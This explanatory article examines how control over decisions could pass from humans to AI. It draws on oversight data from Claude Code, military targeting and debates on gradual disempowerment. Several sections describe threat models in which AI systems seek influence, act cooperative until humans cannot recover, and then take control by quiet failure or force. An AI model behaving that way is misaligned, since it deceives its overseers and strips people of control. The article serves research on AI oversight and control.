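# Gradual and Discrete Handoff of Control from Humans to AI

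## What does it mean to hand control to AI?

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), a handoff is the transfer of control over some class of decisions from humans to AI systems, in one step or many. A bank makes a minor handoff when it lets software approve small loans without a clerk. Researchers worry about much larger cases. *Handoff* (2026), an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the example of a leading AI company whose own AIs choose between research agendas, decide how to build their successors and manage the company's dealings with governments, clients and competitors. A state, a coalition of states or humanity as a whole could also make a handoff.

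Control might pass from humans to AI in a few identifiable acts, such as a vote or a signed order. It might also pass gradually, as officials rely on AI advice a little more each year until their own approval no longer affects the outcome. People disagree about which is more likely and whether a gradual handoff would leave time to correct mistakes, partly because they use "handoff" to mean different things. It can mean that AI has the right to decide, that AI decides in practice, or that AI is powerful enough to do great harm if it tried. These conditions often occur together, but they don't have to.

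### Formal authority and de facto control

Formal authority is the right to decide under a law, a contract or a rule. De facto control is the power to determine what happens, whoever holds the formal authority. A homeowner has formal authority over where the sockets go, but if the owner knows nothing about wiring and agrees to whatever the electrician proposes, the electrician has most of the de facto control.

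Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, illustrates the gap between formal authority and actual control with a child king who trusts a Grand Vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban a new religion or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and more or less ignore the king's. This test doesn't settle who would win a quarrel between them, though the king presumably would if there ever were one.

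Why would a ruler who can overrule never do so? Economists had an answer long before anyone asked the question about AI. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a boss and a subordinate who must choose among projects whose payoffs neither of them knows at the outset. Each can put effort into finding out. The boss succeeds with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. An informed boss simply picks her favourite. An uninformed boss knows that at least one project on the list would be a disaster, so she dares not choose for herself, and she does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes. Her expected payoff is

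E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − (the cost of her own inquiries),

where B is the value to her of her favourite project and α, a number above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite.

Suppose, for illustration, that E is 0.1, e is 0.9 and α is 0.8. The subordinate's proposal then goes through in 81 percent of cases, the boss makes an informed choice in 10 percent, and neither knows enough to act in the other 9 percent. The boss gets about 0.75B on average, before costs. If she refused every proposal she could not judge for herself, she would get only 0.1B. So it is sensible for her to rubber-stamp those proposals, which gives the subordinate what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, even though the boss keeps the right to overrule. Overload and urgency make rubber-stamping more likely because they leave her less time to learn.

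In this model, control passes to whoever knows more, without any deception. We should expect the same with AI systems if they come to know much more than the people who supervise them. The comparison is weakest at α, which represents how well the subordinate's favourite project serves the boss. The model assumes that this project is worth something to the boss, but with AI that is contested. An aligned AI tries to do what the people it serves want. A misaligned AI, which does not, might also be scheming, meaning that it hides its aims in order to gain power or avoid correction. Its supervisors would then be relying on an estimate of α that the AI had helped to produce.

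One reply to Kokotajlo's post proposed another term, "epistemic handoff", for when a president makes every decision personally but works from briefings and analyses that an AI wrote. The commenter thought this looked like "decision handoff in disguise". This arrangement is the ordinary case in the economists' account.

### Trust-handoff and decision-handoff

Kokotajlo's post of March 2026 distinguishes two ways of handing control to AI. In a decision-handoff, AI makes the decisions, whether formally or only in practice. In a trust-handoff, AI could do grave harm if it chose to, so humans rely on it not to. The two can occur together, as with a vizier who runs a kingdom and could probably also seize it. Leaving a house key with a neighbour is a trust-handoff, because the neighbour makes no decisions but could empty the house. Letting a friend order dinner for the table is a decision-handoff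 that requires hardly any trust.

Kokotajlo gives small examples of trust and decision-handoff from programming with Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's AI model Claude writes and runs software on request. Anthropic's tests indicate that Claude could plant security holes that a programmer would miss, but the programmer trusts it to write most of a program because they judge that it probably wouldn't. The programmer then makes a decision-handoff when they stop choosing how to arrange the files or manage the interface, state only the goal, and accept each suggestion with a keystroke unless they can see within two seconds that it is absurd. The terms normally refer to larger cases, in which people trust AIs that could plausibly take over the world if they tried, or let AIs steer the course of society in practice.

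Humans can hand trust to AIs without handing over decisions. In AI 2027, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo refers to, human executives and politicians spend months arguing and giving orders that are obeyed, while the AIs are already on course to take over. In the reverse case, AIs would make every important decision, but humans and other AIs would watch them so closely that an attempted takeover would fail. Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine, so he thinks of decision-handoff as the more intense kind, which comes later. The difficulty seems to be one of scale, since handing over decisions without trust is ordinary when little depends on them, as with a dinner order.

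In another exchange under the post, a commenter equated handing off trust with giving up on control. Kokotajlo replied that people may already have given up on control, in the sense that they make little effort to keep it, while AIs are still too weak to take advantage of this. Trust-handoff therefore requires both access, which humans grant, and the AIs' own ability to exploit it.

The two kinds of handoff also require different evidence. Evidence that an AI won't betray people is enough for handing over trust, but handing over decisions also requires evidence that it shares their aims and has good judgment. Kokotajlo compares the choice to a nonprofit's board hiring a chief executive. Some candidates might lie to the board, push out their rivals and eventually become impossible to dismiss. Another might be scrupulously honest and obey every order but still be a bad choice, because their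 different philosophy or greater appetite for risk would take the organisation somewhere the board never meant to go.

Kokotajlo's main reason for handing trust to AI is that the alternatives may be worse. In an arms race on the edge of war, for instance, leaders want a more capable negotiator but cannot get one without putting it in a position to betray them. He predicts that powerful people will hand off trust too early, while the risks still exceed the benefits, and decisions too late, after humans in the loop have become mostly an obstacle. He is not confident of this, and the chief-executive comparison gives one reason why a gap between handing off trust and handing off decisions could be wise.

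Handing off trust and handing off decisions both come in degrees. People may trust one copy of one model that guards a network, or a whole population of rival AIs that could do harm only if all of them colluded. In either case, doing harm might be easy for the AIs or merely possible. Decisions range from those of an armed drone with no human involved in combat to those of an AI that submits every proposal to people who think hard and veto freely. Kokotajlo adds that if the people think hard enough, it stops being a handoff. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* also treats deference as a spectrum. Deference means letting AI do the work and make the judgments in a domain without humans checking the substance.

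One can roughly measure how much control people hand over by counting the decisions that they and the AI each make. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). The count gives trivial and important decisions equal weight, and it depends on a model's reading of the transcript. Still, it places the typical user well between full control and full handoff, with real authority over the plan.

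### Three senses of "discrete"

"Discrete" may describe a human act, a threshold or a jump in technology, so two people can agree on every fact about a transition and still disagree about whether it was discrete.

A discrete decision is an act by identifiable people, on a particular date, that gives AI authority it did not have before. An everyday equivalent is signing a power of attorney. Anthropic announced such a decision about Claude Code on 7 August 2026, and it took effect a week later. Users had previously approved individual actions by default when prompted. The decision changed the default for subscribers to several plans, so that an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks the ones that look dangerous.

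Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that users had lost much of their de facto control before auto mode became the default. They were already approving 97 percent of permission prompts. That figure proves little on its own, since most commands are harmless, so Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. They might have taken more care with their own projects, and Anthropic had a product change to justify, but the gap between the testers and the classifier is very wide. Users still exercised some judgment over whole plans, rejecting 39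 percent of those Claude presented.

Anyone who dislikes the new default can leave it by pressing Shift and Tab. This is the easiest form of handback, the return of decisions from AI to humans after a handoff. Cleo Nardo's *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) argues that handback is likely enough, even for a whole civilisation, that people should keep their own decision-making institutions in the meantime.

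A threshold is a level of capability, dependence or power that changes the situation once crossed, whether or not anyone decided to cross it. For example, a driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years may discover, when her phone dies, that she can no longer find her way across her own city, and not know when she lost that ability. The most serious threshold is the point of no return, after which humans could not take back control in practice, even if they wanted to.

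Trust-handoff will often be a threshold too, because an AI's ability can grow while its access stays fixed. A programmer who changes no settings may still come to depend more on Claude's good behaviour when a new version arrives. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released. In the same document, it raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

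The remaining sense of "discrete" concerns only the technology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports "a striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Such a leap does not by itself give AI any authority, since a firm can install a far better model without changing its rules about who signs what.

Even when AI capabilities improve smoothly, control can pass to AI in one step, gradually, or not at all. Suppose hospitals in three cities use the same diagnostic AI, which improves by the same small amount every month for ten years. In Leeds, the hospital board makes a discrete decision on a recorded date, voting to let the AI discharge patients without a doctor's signature. In Lyon, doctors still sign every discharge, but by the seventh year none of them has disagreed with the AI in months, so they have lost de facto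 control without anyone deciding to give it up. In Lisbon, doctors keep control because they must write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, and they often stand by it. Whether Leeds or Lyon could take control back depends on how many of their doctors can still diagnose unaided.

Some evidence suggests that AI's capabilities and the permission people give it to act change at different rates. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that, among the longest Claude Code sessions, the time Claude worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice.

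### Can anyone date a handoff?

In the replies to Kokotajlo's post, the LessWrong user Onni doubted that trust-handoff would ever be an event, as the word "handoff" suggests. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and its board and shareholders spend relatively little time watching them, yet nobody says that the owners have "handed off trust" to the staff. Similarly, the workers of a whole society, including public servants, could jointly expropriate its shareholders. If that counts as trust-handoff, the term fits the present world and perhaps almost any other.

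Onni also found that the same arrangement appears on both sides of Kokotajlo's line between keeping trust and handing it off. Kokotajlo mentions, as one ideal, that humanity might never hand off trust because AIs watch one another under some scheme. But the mild end of his trust-handoff spectrum is a system of diverse AIs that watch one another and could do harm only by colluding. With the line so uncertain, a prediction that trust-handoff will happen in a given year can never be definitely wrong. Someone may also defend the modest claim that the AIs in any automated economy could wreck it if they all coordinated, then speak as if a very dangerous handoff were inevitable. Onni thought it unlikely that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like handing off trust.

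Onni would instead ask how much oversight there is, how carefully people have designed the checks and balances, and how far power is concentrated in one AI rather than spread among many competing ones. People already talk about human institutions in similar terms. Voters may let the executive branch escape checks on its power in exchange for punctual trains, and boards hesitate to interfere with a brilliant chief executive.

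Kokotajlo liked the comparison with the working class, said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own proposal, and asked for better terms. He agreed that it would be nice if the concepts were easier to measure, but did not accept that they were unfalsifiable. When another commenter saw little use in the distinction, he explained that it helps critics state their objection more precisely. If a critic objects that a plan hands off to AI as soon as possible, its defenders can reply that humans will still make all the important decisions. That reply does not address the objection if the critic says "hands off trust" instead.

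I think the distinction holds despite the objection, because being able to do harm is different from making the decisions, whatever we call them.

The comparison with employees is also weaker than it looks. Employees have separate interests and would have to find one another and agree to act against shareholders, and most would lose their wages if the firm failed. Thousands of copies of one AI model might have no such differences to overcome. The protection shareholders have from their staff may therefore be missing among AIs, and Onni's question about concentration is a good way to check.

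The complaint about dates is mostly right. Nobody can safely test whether a group of AIs could succeed in a takeover, and the answer ranges from "barely" to "easily" with no natural cutoff. Anyone who predicts a trust-handoff therefore has to specify which AIs, what harm and what chance of success they mean. Decision-handoff is easier to measure, for example through approval rates and shares of decisions, and discrete decisions can be dated because people make them. By August 2026, the wiki entry *Handoff* had divided the idea into seven dimensions, including scope, reversibility and the scrutiny that humans still apply. This partly meets Onni's proposal, but the entry doesn't give units for any of the dimensions.

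One difficulty in measuring oversight is that people can keep reviewing the same amount while their reviews lose most of their value. Testers in Anthropic's experiment were asked to approve or reject every dangerous command, and they approved more than 80% of them.

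## How could control pass to AI gradually?

A review step that has weakened as much as the one in Anthropic's experiment can be one stage in a longer process. AI first gives advice, and its advice then becomes the default. People review the default only nominally, then stop reviewing it, and finally the AI begins to choose which questions come up. People usually have a good reason for each step, and the process can reach the last one without any of them wanting it.

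### From advice to agenda

Suppose the buyers at a supermarket chain decide how much of each product to order, and the chain installs an AI that suggests quantities. Waste falls and the buyers go home earlier. Nobody has grounds to object, because the buyers can ignore any suggestion.

After a year the software fills in the order form itself, and a buyer who wants a different number has to type it in. The chain's ordering becomes more consistent, but if the buyer overrides the AI's figure and the yoghurt rots, the mistake is hers rather than the system's. A cautious employee will therefore override the AI less often than she thinks she should. The chain could have designed the form differently. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself), however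 capable it is. But anyone who proposes a slower form has to justify the extra hours to managers who have just seen the savings.

Some simple arithmetic explains why review then becomes nominal. Checking one decision is worth about

p·d·L − c,

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer notices, L the loss that a caught error avoids, and c the cost of the check. Suppose that the AI gets one order line in 500 badly wrong, that such an error costs £2,000, and that a check takes 50p of the buyer's time. If she catches 17 percent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, each check gains the chain about 18p. If she catches 5 percent, as they did later on, each check loses 30p. So review can stop paying for itself without any improvement in the AI, simply because the reviewer's attention has gone. The shakiest number here is p. A firm estimates it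 from ordinary mistakes, which tell it little about a scheming AI or about a rare error large enough to sink the business.

Dropping the review is now easy to defend. The manager saves staff hours and the buyer avoids a tedious job. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers added little to the classifier's protection. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the classifier let through, so the two together would have stopped 943. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This second comparison is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to one or the other.

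Before Anthropic changed the default, many programmers had already stopped reviewing each action. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the permission prompts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40 percent. The share rose smoothly with experience, which Anthropic took as a sign of accumulating trust, though some users may only have been setting the tool to suit a preference they already had. Claude Code users get a lot of experience with the tool, averaging 20 hours a week according to Anthropic.

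The same study contains evidence against the idea that users simply stop paying attention as they gain experience. Users with about ten sessions' experience interrupted Claude in about 5 percent of turns, and those with much more experience did so in about 9 percent. Among Anthropic's own staff, however, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes the more experienced users as stepping in when something looks unusual. They had stopped approving every action and started supervising the whole run. This may well be a better use of their attention, but they catch only what looks wrong to them.

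In the last stage, the supermarket's AI decides which product lines to put to the board and which figures count as success. The directors save time and get better papers for their meetings. It is hard for anyone to object because no one sees these decisions being made, and a director can't reject a proposal that the AI never showed her. Programmers have mostly kept this power so far, since they still make most of the planning decisions.

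### Approval at forty an hour

Air strikes can't be undone, unlike most bad commands a programmer runs. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

A single officer approving every target in turn would have had less than a minute and a half for each, which is long enough to compare a name with a set of coordinates but hardly long enough to consider whether a building still matches its description in the file. Twenty officers working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour per target. Planners may also have examined many of the targets weeks before the war, in which case the hourly rate measures the speed of the attack, not the time spent on review. So the figure of 1,000 does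 not by itself show that human approval was nominal. Better evidence would be how often reviewers refused a target and whether they could consult anything besides the system's output.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web.

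These statements can both be true, because Amodei's assurance is about formal authority and the complaint about over-reliance is about de facto control. A human may have made the final decision with no practical way to discover that the file was out of date.

### Why competitors delegate

In a war, a side that pauses to check its AI's decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made a more general version of this argument in 2018. He imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that no human can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse everything they don't understand and permanently give up much of what AI could do for them. A society without rivals might accept that loss. But rivals who approve such designs will advance faster, and Christiano expected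 faster progress to bring a larger share of the world's resources even if nobody fought over them.

He thought competition was in a sense the whole problem, but added that people would deploy AI early even without rivals, because most people want nicer things next year. Without competition, he thought, some of the problem would remain, perhaps a third as large.

The argument depends on a trade-off between the AI that is best at winning and the AI that most reliably does what people want. If researchers could build an AI that did both equally well, people could delegate to it without giving up safety. Christiano was working on a method to achieve this. A person uses several copies of the current AI as assistants while training the next one, and by the end of training the person's part is very small. His remedy is therefore also a gradual handoff, but he hoped the AI would stay aligned throughout.

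A defender of the later paper *Gradual Disempowerment* reduced the argument to a contest between two teams of humans and AIs, in which only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Team B asks for the same, on condition that its humans remain in charge. Team A survives, but its humans are no longer in charge. The argument requires that keeping humans in charge reduces a team's power and that the less powerful team doesn't survive. But supermarkets usually survive coming second to a competitor, and a regulator who holds both teams to the same rule removes Team B's disadvantage.

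The severity of rivalry matters a great deal here, but there is little data on it. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests (finished changes to a program). The people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive. Still, a manager would notice a difference of that size, and it could lead them to have permission prompts switched off long before anyone's survival was at stake.

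### A whimper or a bang

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes where this could lead if people don't solve alignment. Its first half argues that machine learning is good at reaching goals that can be measured over a short period, because it can try many strategies and keep whatever works. It is therefore better suited to persuading someone to vote for a candidate than to helping them work out whether they should, which is harder to measure.

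As the methods improve, the measure becomes a worse guide to what it stands for. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by hiding their failures and pressuring the people who complain. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, and their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has had an effect. For a while people notice and improve the measures. Then that job also becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so they delegate it to systems that pursue measurable goals of their own. A country that slows down falls behind. Educated people disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, since for a time everyone really is getting richer, and there may never be a time when most of them agree that it has gone wrong.

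The second half adds AIs that want influence. Training selects systems that perform well, and an AI that wants influence has a strong reason to perform well because doing so will gain it more. Giving extra responsibility to AIs that seem cooperative rewards them for seeming cooperative. Such systems are useful and well behaved at first. Once humans can no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once, the AIs have less reason to behave well, and a war or a serious cyberattack might set off a cascade of failures. Humans could also lose control quietly, with a general giving an order and discovering that it has no effect.

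Commenting on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman doubted that the slow phase would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the manipulation, and that if they had lost the ability to do so, the slide would continue to a nearly total loss of control. He also thought the post obscured the fact that AIs would end up commanding the armies. Christiano accepted that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker, with something like a year between things going badly wrong and a takeover by force. He had focused on it because he thought it contained people's last chances to act. His median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

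### Institutions that no longer need people

Christiano's story begins with a failure to align AI. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the January 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, starts with institutions instead. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they have depended on people to function.

Firms pay wages because they need workers, and the workers' spending steers production towards what people want. If machines do the work more cheaply, most people lose both that income and the influence it gave them over production.

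States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. The paper cites the example of rentier states, whose governments depend less on their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue. An automated economy could make any government less dependent on its citizens for revenue, and automated police and offices could reduce its need for their labor.

Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so cultures that made their members unproductive or killed them tended to disappear. Once AIs produce much of the culture and can pass it on to one another, ideas that are bad for people can keep spreading without human minds.

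Losing control in one of these areas weakens control in the others. For example, automated firms could grow rich and lobby for looser rules on automation. More people would then lose their jobs and have less to offer a government that might have protected them, while AI-written news presented the change as progress. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that people who hear the argument keep moving the burden from one institution to the next. They say the state will redistribute income if wages vanish, put their hopes in democratic culture if the state needs its citizens less, and go back to economics or government if culture drifts. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the declining need for humans weakens all three institutions at once, so the last one people rely on would have to protect them without help from the other two.

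Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until a further shock causes a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses much the same definition and adds that no single agent or defining event causes such a catastrophe. The final shock alone doesn't explain what went wrong, because a healthier society would have survived it. In Kulveit's version, people could lose control without any shock, while shops stay open and elections take place on schedule. The first half of Christiano's post is closer to Kulveit's version, and his cascade of failures is closer to Kasirzadeh's accumulative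 risk.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both gradual accounts and notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while people were still useful to firms and governments, much of the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe would stop growing too.

### Would aligned AI warn people in time?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised what is probably the most serious objection. He argues that if each AI really tries to do what the person it works for wants, people would ask their AIs what a proposed way of running a company or a government would lead to. If the answer was that they would lose all their power, they would choose something else. Shareholders and presidents like having power, so selfishness should be enough to make them ask, even without wisdom or public spirit.

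Tom Davidson developed the case further in his August 2025 essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that people who earn no wages can still own capital, which AI can invest for them, and that governments can tax whatever AIs earn. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and he doubts they would compete so hard that they lost everything if they had truthful advisers to warn them. He finds it much more plausible that a small elite would keep control and everyone else would lose it. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans even with alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to aligned AI might be good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that people could deal with a slow problem as it appeared.

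Kulveit replies that the objection takes for granted whom the AI is aligned to. He argues that large companies and governments will build the most capable systems, and that weaker AIs will have changed those institutions by the time anyone can ask a superhuman adviser for help. He also does not accept that the people at the top control the institutions they lead. His example is British taxation. English kings once had a real say over customs duties and could spend the proceeds. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king now has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is spent.

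The example supports his argument less than it seems to. As another commenter pointed out, English kings did not lose their power without noticing. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave up their remaining power with those precedents in mind. If AIs gained power the same way, there would be open conflict somewhere, then peaceful surrender elsewhere.

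Other replies accept that people would get good advice but doubt that they would act on it. One defender of the paper cited climate change, where scientists agree about the danger and governments still do too little. That is a fair answer to anyone who expects warnings to produce global cooperation, but a weaker one to Greenblatt, who expects individuals to protect their own positions without cooperating. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual disempowerment*, a commenter suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that faithfully follows an unwise person's preferences will not make the person wise. For example, someone who doesn't want his beliefs questioned will get an assistant that doesn't question them. Developers could build AI that pushes its users towards better judgment, but then the AI would be steering them, which is close to the loss of human control that people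 want to avoid.

Corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down, might also help. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* thinks it would solve exactly this problem. But that must depend on who is entitled to make the corrections, which raises Kulveit's question about companies and governments again.

One critic in the *Gradual disempowerment* discussion asked for a simple scenario, plausible at every step, that ends with AIs in power rather than shareholders or dictators. Davidson, himself a critic, came closest to supplying one. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling AIs that are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. The companies compete by making their products flattering and slightly addictive. Customers adopt beliefs that excuse their dependence, such as that an AI's own projects are as good a use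 of resources as any. People who refuse to use these AIs keep their principles but fall behind. Davidson doubts that AI would stay at this middling level of alignment for long, since millions of AIs would be working on the problem in the meantime. Shulman made nearly the same point in 2019.

Another participant put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, or extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, at around 40 percent, and the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI, after countermeasures, at perhaps 10 percent. The 40 percent includes concentration of power, which Davidson counts separately and also considers likely, so it does not necessarily contradict Davidson's view.

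The critics have the stronger argument on whether every human would lose control. Nobody has yet explained convincingly why the last few people with formal authority would lose it if they had honest advisers and strongly wanted to stay in charge. But the critics have conceded much of the case that everyone else would lose control, and for those people it may not matter much whether an AI or its few owners make the decisions that shape their lives. Davidson's confidence that people can respond to problems as they appear also assumes that they could still take work back from AI, which becomes harder as skills and staff disappear.

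### Different domains at different times

Kulveit and colleagues at the ACS research group, which studies the alignment of complex systems, had earlier argued that there would be many transitions to AI instead of one. In each domain, people outperform AI at first. Then comes what the group calls a cyborg period, when humans and AI do better together than either could alone. Some domains then enter an AI period, in which human help adds nothing or makes the result worse. Chess and go have been through the whole sequence. Other domains may skip the cyborg period or never leave it.

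A single job can be in two of these periods at once. Anthropic's testers barely improved on the classifier when approving individual commands, so human review of commands is near the end of its cyborg period. But users still reject many of Claude's plans, and if those rejections improve the software, planning is still a task for humans and AI together.

The order of the transitions could matter as much as their speed. If AI became good at helping people negotiate and keep agreements before it transformed military strategy, governments would be better able to agree on limits by the time they needed them. It would also help if AI sped up alignment research before other AI research. Staggered transitions might reduce the risk Kulveit raises of institutions failing together, because people who still had control in one domain could use it to protect another. Persuasion is the worst domain for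 AI to transform first, because voters and officials would be deciding how far to limit AI in every other domain after it had already shaped what they believed about it.

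## Why might a slow transition still contain discrete decisions?

Even if control passes to AI at different times in different domains, someone may still have to say yes or no along the way. These decisions are worth identifying because they give people a chance to refuse. In a comment in Ngo's *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, the philosopher Will MacAskill thought that changing the first AI's goals would have an enormous effect if a single dominant AI quickly took control of the world, but that the outcome would be much harder to change predictably if many generations of AI gradually took over the economy. A slow transition that included a few unavoidable decisions would be easier to influence, since people could prepare for them.

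Four arguments suggest that it would include some. They concern legal authority, disagreements, physical connections and promises that nobody can take back.

### Authority that someone has to grant

Suppose a charity uses an AI to prepare its payments. The AI picks the supplier, fills in the amount and drafts the covering letter, but the bank pays only when the treasurer signs. The AI can gradually take over more of the treasurer's work, but it gains the right to spend money only when the trustees vote to let the bank accept its instructions. That vote either passes or fails, on a date recorded in the minutes. Statutes that let government agencies automate decisions work in much the same way.

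The trustees can instead hand over their authority in parts, dividing it by stakes (the AI may pay up to £500), by subject (only electricity bills) or by duration (three months, after which the permission lapses). Each vote is still a discrete decision, but a small one that few people will turn up to oppose. If the trustees double the limit every year, it rises from £500 to £512,000 in ten years, even though each vote makes the same proportional increase as the one before.

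A legal step that looks unavoidable may also turn out to be avoidable. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots. Humans would run the command, so creating it would not in itself give AI any authority, but it illustrates how a legal requirement might be avoided. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the Senate must confirm its commander and some of its budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. In a memo that Vincent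 obtained, the officials in charge of the project wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". They might therefore assemble much of the command from powers the Pentagon already has.

Another reply is that a formal act may only ratify what has already happened. If the treasurer has signed everything unread for two years, the trustees' vote doesn't change who chooses the payments, but it does change what someone must do to stop one. Before the vote, a suspicious treasurer could block a payment by not signing it. Afterwards, the money goes out unless somebody notices and acts in time. This makes no difference in an ordinary month, but if a criminal takes control of the AI, the charity could lose all its money.

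### The last word in a disagreement

People and AI can share work in any proportion, as programmers do with Claude. Final authority over a decision seems harder to share. If an officer wants to hold fire and the AI recommends shooting, one of them has to be overruled.

Let D be the fraction of decisions on which the human and the AI disagree, and s the fraction of those disagreements that the human wins. Compared with leaving the AI to itself, the human changes the outcome in

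D·s

of all cases. The argument treats s as either 1 or 0. But a rule can set it anywhere in between, for instance by giving the officer the last word only near hospitals, or only if she objects within ten seconds. Cutting the ten seconds to five lowers s without abolishing her veto. A rule might also require both the officer and the AI to agree before anything happens, so that each has a veto and neither can act alone. That works where doing nothing is a safe choice, which it isn't when a missile is on its way.

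D can also fall without any change in the rules. A reviewer might see 1,000 of an AI's decisions a month, disagree with 100 and overrule all of them. Ten years later, she might disagree with only two a month and overrule both. Her authority would be the same, but her influence would have fallen by 98 percent. If her employer then abolished her veto, the AI would gain control of only two more decisions a month.

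*Types of Handoff to AIs* includes a fictional case of this from *AI 2027*. A committee has the right to overrule a group of superintelligent AIs. Whenever it has objected, the AIs have patiently explained why it was mistaken, and it has ended up agreeing, so its objections have only caused delay. So when the AIs negotiate a complicated treaty with their Chinese counterpart and put it into effect, the committee raises no objection.

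By the time anyone formally gives up the final say, then, it may matter very little in most months, except in a rare disagreement with a great deal at stake. A veto that someone uses once in ten years to stop an AI from doing something monstrous could be worth more than all the routine corrections combined. The argument from disagreement is sound in such cases, provided that the person with the veto can still recognise them.

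### Connected or not

Control of some equipment seems impossible to hand over gradually. An AI either can or can't send a valid launch order to a nuclear missile, and nobody can partly launch a missile or recall it afterward. Until someone gives an AI the ability to send that order, its mistake about an incoming attack can only mislead the people who decide whether to launch.

But the connection is one part of a larger process, and people can disagree about where that process begins. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, makes this point about the phrase "human in the loop", which usually means that a person takes part directly in a decision. He uses the example of a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. The driver sets the speed and steers, so she is in the loop if the loop is driving, but she only watches if the loop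 is keeping a safe distance. The US Air Force has the same difficulty with its planned uncrewed aircraft, which will fly beside a piloted jet whose pilot "calls plays", like a coach. The pilot gives the order, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, has counted a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

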